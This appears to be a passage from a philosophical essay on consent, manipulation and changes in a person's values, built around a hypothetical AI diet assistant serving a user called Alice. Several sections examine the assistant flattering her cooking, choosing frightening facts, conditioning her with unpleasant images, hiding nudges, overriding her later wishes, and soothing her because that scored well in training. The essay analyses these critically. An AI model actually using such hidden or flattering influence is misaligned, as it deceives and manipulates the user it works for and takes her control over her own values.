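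### Ignorance, autonomy and deal-breakers

Faden and Beauchamp hold that people act less autonomously to the extent that they rely on false beliefs about what they are doing. Taylor (2024) rejects this widespread view in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*. In his example, a man with high blood pressure will not take any drug with sexual side effects. His doctor wants him to take a drug that she knows has these effects, so she tells him that it doesn't. In a second version, the doctor believes what she tells him. The man has the same false belief in both versions, but someone else directs his decision only in the first. In a third version, the doctor gives him a list that omits the side effects because she is too lazy to correct it. Taylor thinks that she also leaves his autonomy intact, because she doesn't care whether he takes the drug.

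In Taylor's main argument, a man named Seamus grew up in Scotland, where he learned about raccoons from cartoons and came to think they were a few inches long. When he sees ordinary raccoons in America, he calls the police to report monsters. Taylor argues that autonomy is self-direction, so whether Seamus is autonomous in making the call does not depend on the size of raccoons. The view Taylor rejects implies that Seamus would have been more autonomous if raccoons had been smaller.

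Consent requires more than self-direction. Taylor describes a woman who believes that nobody should ever intentionally break human skin. She agrees to a lung biopsy, thinking it involves a tube down her throat, and her doctor doesn't realize she has misunderstood. She directs herself throughout, but she does not consent to an incision. Taylor explains that a person's consent depends on the world being a certain way, so it fails if she is unaware of a deal-breaker, a fact that would have made her refuse. The fact can concern the event itself or its relation to other things. In an example from the philosopher Tom Dougherty, Courtney, who would never store a dictator's property, agrees to store a pair of skis without knowing that they belonged to Stalin.

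In Taylor's view, not knowing about a better alternative does not invalidate consent. If I agree to date Jill without knowing that I could have dated Jack, I have still agreed to date Jill. Likewise, Alice's consent is valid even if she doesn't know that a dietitian could have helped her faster. But it is not valid if she doesn't know that a lentil company is paying her assistant's maker and would have refused had she known. The line between these cases is not always clear. For example, "the slowest available method" describes both the method she accepted and its alternatives.

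Taylor's distinction between governing oneself and giving consent limits what follows from Paul's argument. Even if nobody can foresee what new values will be like, a person who asks for them may still be wholly self-directed. She may nonetheless fail to give consent because she didn't know some particular fact.

Changes in values also create a problem that the biopsy case does not have, because the absence of complaints afterwards is poor evidence that the person consented. The woman in the biopsy case objects when she wakes because she still believes that breaking skin is wrong. If the treatment had also removed that belief, she would wake untroubled, but her consent would still have failed because it depended on a condition she cared about when she gave it.

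### Flattery, fear and hidden conditioning

Eyal points out that people consent to an act under a description. A man who lets a doctor touch him as part of a cancer examination has not agreed to the same touch for another purpose. Faden and Beauchamp add that a person can authorise someone broadly, to act within general guidelines, or narrowly, to carry out one carefully defined procedure. In the variant, Alice named the result she wanted and left the methods open.

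Philosophers disagree about how to fill such gaps. Taylor thinks that the more events differ from what a person had in mind, the less likely it is that the person consented to them. Dougherty once held a similar view but now thinks that consent is a public matter and that a person's intentions alone cannot determine its scope. Taylor takes his later view to imply that the biopsy patient did consent to the biopsy, and objects that this confuses whether the patient consented with whether the doctor was to blame.

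Both views permit recipes and reminders if Alice pictured them. The views differ when she has a private reservation. Suppose an eating disorder in her teens has left her unwilling to discuss calories with anyone, and she doesn't mention this. On Taylor's view, an assistant that brings up calories acts outside her consent, though blamelessly, while on Dougherty's it may have acted within the ordinary meaning of her words. Under either view, it is sensible to ask her, since this takes only a few seconds.

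Her request partly covers flattery. Anyone who asks for help with a habit expects some encouragement, and an assistant gives her that when it truthfully tells her she has cooked five nights in a row. But if it praises a burnt lentil stew because praise keeps her cooking, she isn't getting what she thought she was accepting, because she takes the praise as an opinion of the stew. If she had known the assistant would praise whatever she cooked, she might have told it not to bother.

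Fear is similar. A true account of what salt does to her arteries may frighten her, but she would expect that kind of information and can weigh it for herself. If the assistant chooses the most frightening true story every evening, it goes beyond what she would expect, because it is selecting facts for their emotional effect on her.

Hidden conditioning is the hardest method to read into Alice's request. Suppose the assistant works something faintly disgusting into its reply whenever she mentions burgers, until the thought of one makes her queasy. This gives her the result she asked for, but it works by building an association she hasn't noticed, and few people who ask for help with their diet have that in mind. An observer also couldn't tell from her words that she had allowed it. So her consent doesn't cover it under Taylor's view or Dougherty's.

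Alice could extend her consent, for example by telling the assistant to do whatever works. Faden and Beauchamp accept that a patient can, unusually, authorise a doctor to make all treatment decisions, so breadth alone doesn't make consent invalid. But Alice's consent would be riskier than the patient's because it would give the assistant control over the preferences she would later use to review its decisions.

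Clinical trials suggest a safer way. People in a placebo trial can agree in advance that they may get an inactive pill, without knowing which pill they are taking. Eyal reports that prominent bioethicists condemn doctors who secretly give placebos in ordinary care. The pills may be identical in both cases, but only the trial participants agreed not to be told which pill they were taking. Alice could similarly consent in advance to the assistant sometimes pairing burgers with unpleasant images over the next month, without warning her each time. This leaves open whether her consent would make the method acceptable if it is a form of manipulation.

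Outcomes need limits too. If a method makes burgers disgusting to Alice, the disgust may spread to all meat, or to eating with other people. Her request to lose one craving isn't consent to losing her appetite. She is more likely to notice that she is losing more than the craving if she and the assistant have said beforehand what should stay the same.

### Taking consent back

Consent normally lasts only until the person withdraws it. A doctor may not treat a competent patient who refuses, even if the patient repeatedly consented earlier, and research participants may leave a study at any point. The right to withdraw protects a person less when she has agreed to a change in her own values. She may lose any wish to stop the change if it succeeds, and stopping it halfway does not automatically restore the values she has already lost.

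Some people want to give up the right to withdraw consent. In a Ulysses contract, a person asks others to hold her to her present decision even if she later objects. The name comes from Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and told them beforehand to ignore his pleas. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, reports that Dougherty defends some of these contracts. Dougherty thinks that present dissent normally overrides earlier consent, but not when pain, fear or something similar has temporarily disturbed the person's mind. On this view, if a patient agreed to surgery without anaesthetic and then begs the surgeon to stop, the surgeon may carry on.

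Dougherty also imagines "Subtle Sirens", whose song leaves its listeners calm and rational but permanently changes what they want. If Odysseus then calmly asks his sailors to untie him, Dougherty thinks they must. On this view, a Ulysses contract can protect a person from a disturbance but not from a real change in values. Under such a contract, Alice's assistant could ignore her plea for chips at midnight but not her considered decision that she would rather enjoy her food.

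Sun denies that the surgeon may continue. In her main example, a woman called Jessica was about to jump from a cliff on a rope swing. Earlier that day she had told her boyfriend Clayton to push her if she couldn't jump. At the edge she repeatedly told him not to, and he pushed her anyway. She was glad afterwards, but Sun thinks he seriously wronged her, because valid consent to serious interference with one's body is always revocable.

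Sun argues that knowing a lot now may not be enough for someone to commit herself in advance. A woman may know everything about a dress when she tries it on, but her body or taste may change within a year, so she may be badly placed to promise to wear it then, unaltered. Similarly, Jessica could watch dozens of videos without learning how frightened she would be. Sun still considers advance consent valid until the person revokes it. She also argues that mistakenly acting on someone's body without consent wrongs her in a way that mistakenly holding back does not.

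Sun's second argument is that consent protects a person's experience of her own body as well as her considered plans, so even someone too frightened to choose autonomously keeps the power to say no. She limits her conclusion to the body and accepts that people can give property away irrevocably. Values don't clearly belong to either category. An assistant that only talks to Alice never touches her body. But Gerald Dworkin, whom Eyal quotes, explained the body's special importance by remarking that he could move out of a house he disliked but not out of his body, and Alice can't leave her values either. The argument about information is especially strong here, because what Alice might learn about herself as her values change is what she would need to know to decide whether to continue.

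Psychiatric patients have practical experience with such contracts, known as self-binding directives. A person with bipolar disorder, for example, can ask in advance for treatment that she expects to refuse when she is ill. In a 2021 study in *The Lancet Psychiatry*, Tania Gergel and colleagues analysed comments from 565 people with the condition in a British survey and found that 82% endorsed such directives. Most of those who endorsed them said that their thinking became distorted when they were unwell. This reason fits Dougherty's exception for disturbance, but it does not support binding someone who has simply come to see things differently.

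### The Russian nobleman

Derek Parfit's example of a Russian nobleman, from *Reasons and Persons*, concerns that second kind of change. The young man has socialist ideals and will one day inherit great wealth. He signs a document giving it to the peasants, which only his wife can revoke. Expecting to grow more conservative, he makes her promise never to revoke it, whatever he says later. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard the man asking her to revoke it as "his corrupted later self". In middle age he asks her to revoke it.

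The case for the younger man is that he foresaw this request and told her how to treat it, and she promised to do as he asked. She would therefore betray him by giving way. She might add that only he could release her from the promise, and he is no longer there to do it. If a person's later views could always cancel his earlier instructions, nobody could commit himself to an ideal he was likely to outgrow.

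The older man can answer that he is neither drunk nor frightened. He can reason as well as before, he has twenty more years of experience, and the inheritance is now his. Sun draws on Nietzsche's idea that a person must be able to answer for his own future before he has the authority to bind it. The young man's demand for a promise showed that he couldn't answer for his. Pettigrew raises a related objection to the theory that people should always carry out the plan they once judged best. Under that theory, anyone who had a plan for his whole life could never act on new preferences, and it isn't clear why his past preferences should constrain him so much.

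The wife in Parfit's example seems to have obligations to both the younger and the older man, and Sun takes this to show that the younger man lacked full authority over the older one. That conclusion is plausible, but the promise also concerned money, which people can often give away permanently. If the younger man had asked her to keep him a socialist by hiding newspapers from him and having friends praise his radical opinions, the older man's complaint would be much stronger, because he would be objecting to what she was doing to his mind.

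The same distinction applies to Alice. If she tells the assistant in March not to order burgers for her, and it still declines in June, it withholds help but leaves her judgment alone, and she can order one herself. If she calmly tells it in June to stop working on her craving and it continues, it is changing her against her present will, on the authority of an earlier self whose outlook she no longer shares. Her earlier request might justify a delay in accepting new instructions about food. Some institutions require a one-day wait between asking for consent and acting on it, and Alice could ask the assistant to do the same. That would separate most midnight cravings from changes of mind while still letting her June decision take effect. A request to stop influencing her should take effect at once, since she loses little from a day's pause even if she meant the request for only an hour.

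### Consent to value change in medicine

Doctors and therapists already offer treatments that may change what patients care about, most commonly psychotherapy. In "Changes in Some Moral Values Following Psychotherapy" (1955), David Rosenthal studied twelve patients and found that those who improved tended to move towards their therapists' moral values, while those who didn't improve tended to move away. Twelve patients are far too few to estimate how often this happens. A 2017 review by Brent Roberts and colleagues of 207 studies of therapy and other interventions found that personality traits changed by about 0.37 of a standard deviation over an average of 24 weeks. Most of the change was in emotional stability, which is usually what patients wanted help with, so the review provides little evidence about changes in their morals or politics.

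A therapist who took Rosenthal's finding seriously would tell a new client that her views about work, sex or family might shift during treatment, possibly towards the therapist's own. This warning would take one sentence and give the client a reason to ask what the therapist's views are.

Psychedelic therapy has prompted more detailed proposals, because patients report experiences of unity, of losing their sense of self-importance, or of meeting God. Some medical ethicists argue that psilocybin, the active drug in magic mushrooms, needs an enhanced consent process because it may change a patient's personality and worldview as well as relieve her symptoms. Katherine MacLean, Matthew Johnson and Roland Griffiths (2011) measured personality in healthy volunteers before and after a high dose. Openness, a trait that includes imagination and interest in new ideas, increased, and it was still higher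 more than a year later among those who had a mystical experience during the session. The volunteers had chosen to take part in research on a hallucinogen, so the result may not apply to depressed patients.

Others think the worry about consent is exaggerated. A patient who can't imagine the experience may still know that she wants to escape her present condition and that the treatment has a fair chance of helping. *Transient or transformative?* argues that the altered state is usually only the beginning, and that lasting change requires the patient to work on it when she is sober. If so, she has many chances to reject a new outlook after the drug has worn off. But she does that work after the experience has begun to affect her, and often with a therapist's help, so consent to the drug should also cover what the therapist will encourage her to make of the experience.

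Deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease, may change a patient's personality or identity, but the evidence is thin. Frederic Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen (2018) reviewed more than 1,500 articles and found that many ethicists mentioned such changes but few primary studies supported the claims. A surgeon therefore can't honestly give a patient a percentage for the risk. She can describe the reported cases, admit that nobody knows how common lasting changes are, and suggest that he talk to his family about which changes he would mind.

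One reported case combines nearly all these difficulties. In 2004 Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a 62-year-old Dutch man whose stimulator relieved his Parkinson's disease but made him manic, and drugs did not control the mania. With the stimulator off, he was competent to decide but severely disabled. His doctors switched it off and asked him what he wanted. He chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital, where he would be able to move but no longer competent to make the same decision. The doctors could ask him while the stimulation was not affecting him, and could later switch it off and ask again. Alice's assistant has no way to bring back initial Alice and ask whether this was what she meant.

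## Whether consent can make manipulation acceptable

Suppose Alice agrees in advance, as people in a placebo trial do, to a month in which the assistant sometimes pairs burgers with unpleasant images without warning. If a stranger did this to her without asking, most people would call it manipulation. It is unclear whether Alice's agreement stops the assistant's pairings from being manipulation, only makes the manipulation permissible, or does neither.

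People often confuse this question with whether manipulation can make consent invalid. That second question arises if the assistant frightened or flattered Alice into saying yes. If she agreed freely and the assistant manipulated her afterwards, we can take her consent to be valid, and the question here is what it permits. Both questions depend on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that.

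### Four accounts of manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in 2026, starts with Irving, who has failed to reason Tonya into doing something she doesn't plan to do. He might now charm her, exaggerate the benefits, make her feel guilty, nag her, threaten to sulk, or make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his. People commonly call all of these tactics manipulation, but it is much harder to find something they all have in common. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion.

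Some philosophers think manipulation damages a person's reasoning. Joseph Raz wrote that, unlike coercion, it leaves her options alone but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". This description is too broad if it covers every non-rational influence. A gruesome picture of damaged lungs may tell a smoker nothing new, but showing it to him isn't obviously manipulative, and neither is dressing up for a job interview. Moti Gorin and Massimo Renzo give narrower accounts. Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Renzo says a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she does the wrong thing, or does the right thing for the wrong reason. This leaves open which reasons count. If a friend tempts Alice with a truthful description of a burger, he appeals to the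 pleasure of eating it and ignores her health reasons not to.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, which works in ways people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Their definition covers subliminal messages and misdirection, but not a teenager nagging his parents for a new phone, since they know what he is doing and what he wants.

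Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery. In 1996 Noggle defined it as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion falls short if it doesn't suit the situation. Anne Barnhill adds that the person falls short in ways that are typically against her interests, or probably are in the particular context. The teenager is a problem for these definitions too, because he needn't cause any false belief or unsuitable feeling. In 2025 Noggle held that manipulation works by getting someone to make a mistake, such as giving in to pressure against their better judgment.

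Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give an example of manipulation by pressure. A doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Not all manipulation involves pressure. Iago put none on Othello when he planted the handkerchief that made Othello suspect his wife. Most writers who discuss pressure claim only that it is one kind of manipulation.

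Philosophers such as Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen conclude that no definition of manipulation will cover every case. Cohen thinks people call an influence manipulative when it resembles operating a machine, and that the resemblance comes in degrees. If he is right, there may be no exact point at which Alice's consent turns manipulation into something else. But her consent could still change features that matter, such as how openly the assistant acts and whether she wants the effects.

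It is also unclear whether an assistant can manipulate anyone, because most of these philosophers describe the manipulator as having intentions. Marcia Baron finds it odd to apologise for manipulating someone unintentionally, and *Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) uses her example to show why many theorists require an intention. Klenk has proposed a weaker requirement, that the influencer doesn't care whether the method reveals reasons to the person. The assistant that learned to soothe Alice because soothing scored well loosely meets that condition, since nothing in its training depended on whether she had reason to worry less.

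### Consent that someone gets by manipulation

Medical researchers need volunteers, which gives them a motive to manipulate people into consenting. Faden and Beauchamp held that manipulation invalidates consent when it is substantially controlling, but gave no test for when it is. Mandava and Millum tried to supply one in *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants* (2013) by comparing three kinds of manipulation with coercion.

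In their example of deceptive manipulation, Bill tells Anne that his bicycle is in perfect shape and sells it to her for a hundred dollars. On her first ride, the brakes don't work and part of the gearing falls off. Anne did not consent to buying a broken bicycle, so her consent is invalid. Circumstantial manipulation means using illegitimate means to put someone in a situation where her most reasonable option is to do what the manipulator wants. For example, Peter invites John to an expensive restaurant after deliberately leaving his own wallet at home, and John pays for both of them.

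Motivational manipulation works on a person's desires. For example, a member of the Hare Krishna movement gives a passer-by a flower and then asks for a donation. She has no interest in supporting the movement, but after taking the flower she feels bad about walking on, so she donates. He has made her act on a desire that she would reject as a reason to donate if she thought about it. Mandava and Millum still consider her consent valid, because she knows what he is asking for and where the money will go, and she could easily refuse. They think a threat controls someone, and so invalidates her consent, roughly when it leaves her no reasonable alternative, but the passer-by can still reasonably refuse even if she feels awkward.

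In their view, all three kinds of manipulation disrespect a person's autonomy, so there is always some reason against using them, but only deception invalidates the resulting consent. A researcher may sometimes use the other two if the study is valuable enough and there is no better way to recruit people. This view separates whether the passer-by's consent is valid from whether the man acted well in getting it, and both judgments seem right when only a few dollars are at stake.

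The test works less well when someone agrees to a change in her own values. Suppose the assistant waits to offer Alice a treatment for her craving until she has overeaten and feels disgusted with herself. If she would reject that disgust as a reason the next morning, this is motivational manipulation. By Mandava and Millum's test, her consent would still be valid, since she understands the offer and can say no. The passer-by soon recovers from her embarrassment and can resolve never to take a flower again, but if the treatment works, Alice may never regain the values that would have led her to object. Asking her again the next morning would therefore matter more than it does for a donation.

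The test is even weaker if the manipulation has already changed how the person reflects. Beth's agreement to the dean's second treatment would pass it, even though the brainwashers had replaced the values she uses when she reflects. Mandava and Millum were writing about strategies like the flower, which leave those values in place. For someone like Beth, we would also need the conditions that Mele and others proposed on a preference's history.

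### Asking for nagging, flattery or a secret nudge

Now suppose that nobody has influenced Alice improperly and that she herself tells the assistant to nag her every evening until she starts cooking. None of this is hidden, so by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition it isn't manipulation. If pressure is enough for manipulation, she has asked to be manipulated, because her request doesn't make the nagging any less tiresome. On Noggle's 2025 view, nagging that gets her to cook isn't manipulation, because she thinks she ought to cook and the nagging keeps her from acting against her better judgment.

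Alice is cooking to get some quiet, which Renzo could object is the wrong reason, but she is also carrying out a plan she made for good reasons. In the same way, people who put their alarm clock across the bedroom get up to stop a noise, and by getting up they carry out a plan they made for good reasons the night before.

Suppose Alice asks the assistant to praise whatever she cooks, and later takes its praise of a burnt stew as a real opinion. She then has a false belief about the stew, so by Noggle's 1996 definition the assistant has manipulated her even though she asked for the praise. Barnhill might not count this as manipulation because the flattery is good for her. Robert Goodin's 1980 test counts interference as manipulation only if it is both deceptive and contrary to the person's "putative will". The flattery is deceptive but not contrary to Alice's will, so Goodin would not call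 it manipulation. Still, flattery works only if she believes it, so it will work best after she has forgotten her request, when she can no longer use her knowledge of the arrangement to discount the praise.

She might also ask for nudges, which are subtle influences that steer people towards better choices without forcing them. For example, the assistant could always list lentil dishes first without telling her. She knows that the assistant nudges her, but when she reads the list she doesn't know that its order is a nudge. Whether the nudge is hidden depends on what she has to be aware of. Her request stops it from being manipulation if knowing about the policy is enough, but not if she has to notice each nudge. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum also ask whether she could easily become aware of the influence. That suggests a reasonable compromise, in which the assistant doesn't announce its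 nudges but tells her truthfully about them whenever she asks.

Gorin and Renzo would look at the reasons behind her choice. Being first on a list is no reason to eat something, so a nudge that relies on list order fails to track her reasons on the Tuesday. But her decision to ask for nudges did track her reasons, since she knows that she picks the first thing she sees when she is tired. Neither definition specifies whether to judge a single dinner or the whole arrangement. Judging the whole arrangement seems fairer to someone who designed it, as long as she can still change it.

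Alice can ask the assistant to keep true information from her. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (2025) discusses a persuader who believes a claim and can justify it, but knowingly withholds factually correct evidence. The assistant would be doing this if it left out her doctor's remark about the occasional burger. Her consent may cover the omission if she has already heard the remark and asks the assistant not to repeat it because she uses it as an excuse, but if she has never heard it, she can't know what she is giving up.

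### Whether something wrong remains

On at least one plausible account, the assistant manipulates Alice when it carries out some of these requests. It doesn't follow that the assistant does wrong. Philosophers who think manipulation is "pro tanto" wrong hold that there is always a moral reason against it, though other reasons can outweigh it. Others think there is only a presumption against manipulation, which disappears in some settings. For example, an actor who plays on an audience's emotions doesn't owe them an apology, and neither does a striker who feints to fool a goalkeeper.

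The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a second version of the Tonya case, in which she has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner but is now tempted to go back. Irving manipulates her into keeping her resolution. His manipulation seems right on balance, but it would have been better if he had found another way to help her, which suggests that it was still wrong in some way. Renzo's explanation is that Irving imposes an end on Tonya, even though the end is her own happiness, because he doesn't treat her as free to choose whether and how to pursue it.

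But Tonya never asked Irving for this. If she had told him in advance to use every trick he knew when she weakened, she would have chosen both the end and the means, and Renzo's explanation would be much weaker. It would become somewhat stronger again if she then calmly told Irving that she had reconsidered. Ulysses contracts raise the same difficulty.

Other explanations of why manipulation is wrong also give consent a large role. Patricia Greenspan thinks that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of a relationship, and a request can change those terms. In *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that manipulation insults people's dignity and autonomy, and that it displaces the choices of those whose lives are at stake. The second objection hardly applies when the person whose life is at stake chose the method. Jonathan Parry argues in *Why Paternalism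 Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (LSE, 2026) that each competent adult has a right to control how others may use her good, much as she controls how they may use her property. Alice gave her assistant some permission to act for her benefit when she asked for its help, but she gave her brother none when he doctored her takeaways.

Sophie Gibert thinks manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right, never just because it is manipulation (abstract in Soziopolis, *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4*, 2023). In one of her examples, a basketball player taunts an opponent for playing safe so that he will take bad shots, which she thinks wrongs nobody. On her view, consent to manipulation needs no special theory. A person who consents waives whichever right the method would infringe, such as a right not to be misled, so the manipulation doesn't wrong them.

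Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, replies that manipulation is wrong by default, and that taunts, if they are permissible, are exempted by competitive conventions that the players share and that make the game better for everyone. He also doubts that Gibert can do without a right against manipulation. In a case she discusses, Molly tells Tom, who isn't tall, that their friend Sue has only ever dated tall men. This is true, but Molly says it so that Tom will mistakenly give up on Sue and date Molly instead. Gibert says Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer thinks this right is so similar to a right against manipulation that it is arbitrary to accept one and deny the other.

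The disagreement matters less when someone asks to be manipulated. On Gibert's view Alice waives a right against being misled, and on Parmer's she could presumably waive a right against being manipulated. The two views would differ if the assistant kept flattering her after the month she consented to. Parmer could then say that it wrongfully manipulates her, while Gibert would have to identify another right that the flattery infringes.

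An act can also be wrong despite a valid waiver. Renzo, in *Defective Normative Powers*, imagines someone who borrows a friend's car with permission for an unimportant trip when the friend's family needs it. The friend has waived his right, but taking the car may still be wrong. Alice's consent likewise removes her own complaint about the unpleasant images. It doesn't justify the assistant's choosing them if recipes would have worked, and it doesn't remove her sister's complaint about having to eat with Alice while Alice feels queasy.

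### Legitimate and illegitimate changes of value

Most of these accounts concern single decisions, but Alice's assistant may gradually change what she cares about. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, the AI researcher Nora Ammann tries to say when such a change is legitimate. She argues that human values are malleable, that only some ways of changing them are legitimate, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how they change. She concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. An assistant could therefore also be at fault for preventing legitimate changes in Alice's values.

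Ammann treats the legitimacy of a value change, like that of a government, as a matter of procedure. It depends on how the change came about, not on whether the new values are good. She compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects the music has something he can't yet hear, so he spends weeks listening closely until he loves it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love it. Finley has no particular view of jazz, but a recommendation algorithm keeps supplying videos about it, and within weeks Finley is obsessed.

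Ammann suggests that the cases differ in how far each person determined the process and could still slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any time. The cult's methods took most of that control away from Elsa, even if she chose to go to the first meeting. Finley's case is mixed. Nobody forced the videos on Finley, but the company chose them largely for its profit, and they may have encouraged compulsive viewing. Ammann offers this criterion as a starting point and allows that legitimacy may come in degrees.

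Her criterion explains why asking for a change isn't enough. Alice started the process herself, as Daniel did. But if she doesn't notice the unpleasant images, she can't tell when they have gone far enough, and she has less control over her month than Daniel had over his. She would regain some control if the assistant paused each week to describe what it had done. The criterion seems too strict for changes that nobody can interrupt. A patient can't easily stop a psilocybin session halfway, but a patient who has prepared for months and can reject any new outlook afterwards isn't much like Elsa.

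A deeper objection is that any line of this kind needs a prior standard of good reasoning. Ammann says that the cult exploits Elsa's psychological make-up. But a good teacher also uses his knowledge of his pupils' psychology, and Daniel's weeks of listening affected his ear and habits as well as his judgment. We can say that close listening helps a person judge music, and that the cult's drugs prevent her from judging it, only if we already have a view about which ways of forming a taste are good. Elsa might reply that the drugs removed her prejudices and that she finally heard the music properly. Raz has the same difficulty in explaining what "perverts" means, and Renzo in explaining what it is to respond "adequately" to reasons.

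Ammann could let each person supply the standard, but the cult changed Elsa's standard too. Ammann could instead let observers supply it, but observers tend to find manipulation behind choices they dislike. For example, when the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller wrote a book about sales practices they thought manipulated consumers, Sarah Skwire accused them of contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves.

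The objection shows that no procedure is neutral between all views of good reasoning. But people who disagree about jazz, religion and diet can still agree that someone should be able to learn how she is being changed, hear from critics, and leave. A cult that prizes obedience will reject these conditions, and someone who imposes them should admit to taking a side. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, takes a side openly by defining manipulated behaviour as behaviour that an injustice explains. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that the standard theory of rational choice doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. They want AI assistants to follow standards suited to an assistant's role and negotiated by everyone with a stake in them. Negotiation wouldn't prove the standards correct, but Alice would at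 least know what they were before she asked for help.

### Does openness weaken the influence?

If manipulation is hidden influence, an assistant could avoid manipulating Alice by telling her what it is doing. This disclosure might also protect her by allowing her to resist. Psychologists and economists have tested whether disclosure protects people by studying defaults, which are options that take effect unless a person chooses something else.

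In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), George Loewenstein and colleagues had 758 people fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a document recording how someone wants to be treated if they become too ill to say. The form had default answers. The researchers told some participants about the defaults beforehand, and told others afterwards and let them revise their answers. The defaults still affected what people chose. *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018), by Hendrik Bruns and colleagues, reports a similar result from a laboratory experiment in which about 300 participants decided how much money to give towards cutting carbon emissions. A default amount raised contributions, and telling people that it might influence them, what it was for, or both made no significant difference. Because the participants were divided among several groups, the researchers could have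 missed a modest weakening of the default's effect.

In several experiments reported in *Ethically Deployed Defaults* (2016), Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Ruth Pogacar found that disclosing a default made people think better of whoever had set it but didn't reduce its effect, apparently because people didn't know how to correct for its influence. Someone who learns that lentils come first on a list still has to work out what she would have chosen from a different list.

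Experiments on AI persuasion have mostly tested labels that identify the author. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an AI wrote it, told others that a human expert did, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far their views moved.

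Conversations gave a similar result. Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025) had 955 people discuss a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with a language model that argued against it. Participants became less confident in the belief by about the same amount whether the researchers had described their partner as an AI or as a human expert. Labels do affect how people rate a message, though. In *Working With AI to Persuade* (2023), Elise Karinshak and colleagues found that people rated AI-written pro-vaccination messages above human-written ones, but liked them less when they were labelled as AI-written.

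These results count against the view that openness is enough. A person can know about an influence and still be unable to undo it, so telling Alice about a nudge doesn't by itself give her control over it. The author labels show even less about openness, because a participant who knows that an AI wrote a message hasn't learned why it chose those arguments or what it left out. There is also no reason for the author of a sound argument to matter, and some of the persuasion in these experiments presumably relied on sound arguments.

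But the same results remove a common excuse for secrecy. If a default works about as well after disclosure, an assistant loses little by telling Alice about it, and she can then object. This may not hold for flattery, which depends on her believing it, or for conditioning she would interrupt if she noticed it. The experiments also measured choices on a form, donations or opinions over a short period, and most of the participants had little reason to resist. Someone who learns that an assistant has spent six months changing what she loves might react much more strongly, or might by then see nothing wrong with the change.

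## Approval given after the change

An assistant's maker who never asked Alice's permission to change her might still point out that she now approves. Philosophers use the term "subsequent consent" for approval that comes after an act and is said to justify it. The claim matters most when nobody asked the person beforehand, or when the person would have refused.

The modern discussion began with children. In 1972 Gerald Dworkin described a parent's restrictions as a wager that the child will later recognise their wisdom. Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, applied the idea more widely, using actual consent to determine when one person may coerce another for the other's own good. *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (Van De Veer 1979) quotes her conditions. The person may consent explicitly, either beforehand or afterwards, or may be disposed afterwards to consent if asked or given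 a relevant piece of information.

John Stuart Mill's unsafe bridge suits this proposal well. A man is about to step onto the bridge, there is no time to warn him, and an officer seizes him. The man doesn't want to fall into the river, so he presumably won't mind once he learns the bridge is unsafe. Carter can therefore defend the seizure without claiming that the officer knows better than the man what makes a good life. But the man might still condemn the officer. According to The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, the seizure would still be justified as long as the officer didn't know that the man would object, but seizing him again would be wrong. If so, a person's later attitude is a better guide to how others may treat her from then on than to whether they were right to act earlier.

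The standard objection is that an influencer could manufacture the approval. The dean, for example, could meet Carter's conditions just by hiring better brainwashers for Beth. But *A justification of paternalism* (Carter 1974) already excludes consent obtained by "warping" the other person's preferences. This exception hardly matters when the act is stopping someone from crossing an unsafe bridge, but when the act itself changes preferences, nearly everything depends on which changes count as warping.

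### Is later consent any worse than earlier consent?

Most philosophers had abandoned subsequent consent when Chwang (2009) tried to revive it in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*. He argues that each objection to it counts equally against prior consent. Since everyone accepts that prior consent can make an act permissible, he concludes that subsequent consent can too.

Critics say that people remember their past too favourably. Chwang replies that people also think wishfully about their future. Critics also say that lightning might kill a rescued man before he can approve of the rescue, so its morality would depend on luck. But a surgeon can also be unlucky, if someone has tricked her into believing that a patient consented yesterday. Luck affects both cases if we judge acts by what really happened, and neither if we judge them by what the person acting could reasonably expect. Van De Veer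 found it mysterious that later consent could remove a right the person still had when someone infringed it. Chwang compares this to a bank that lends money today because the borrower will repay it later.

Chwang also distinguishes consent from gratitude. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river just after a poisonous scorpion has crawled into it. You may be glad he did it and still demand that he pay for the bag. You consent afterwards only if you don't mind what he did, in the sense that you give up any claim against him. By this standard, final Alice hasn't consented to the soothing just by being content. Similarly, Beth could enjoy her new working hours and still sue the dean.

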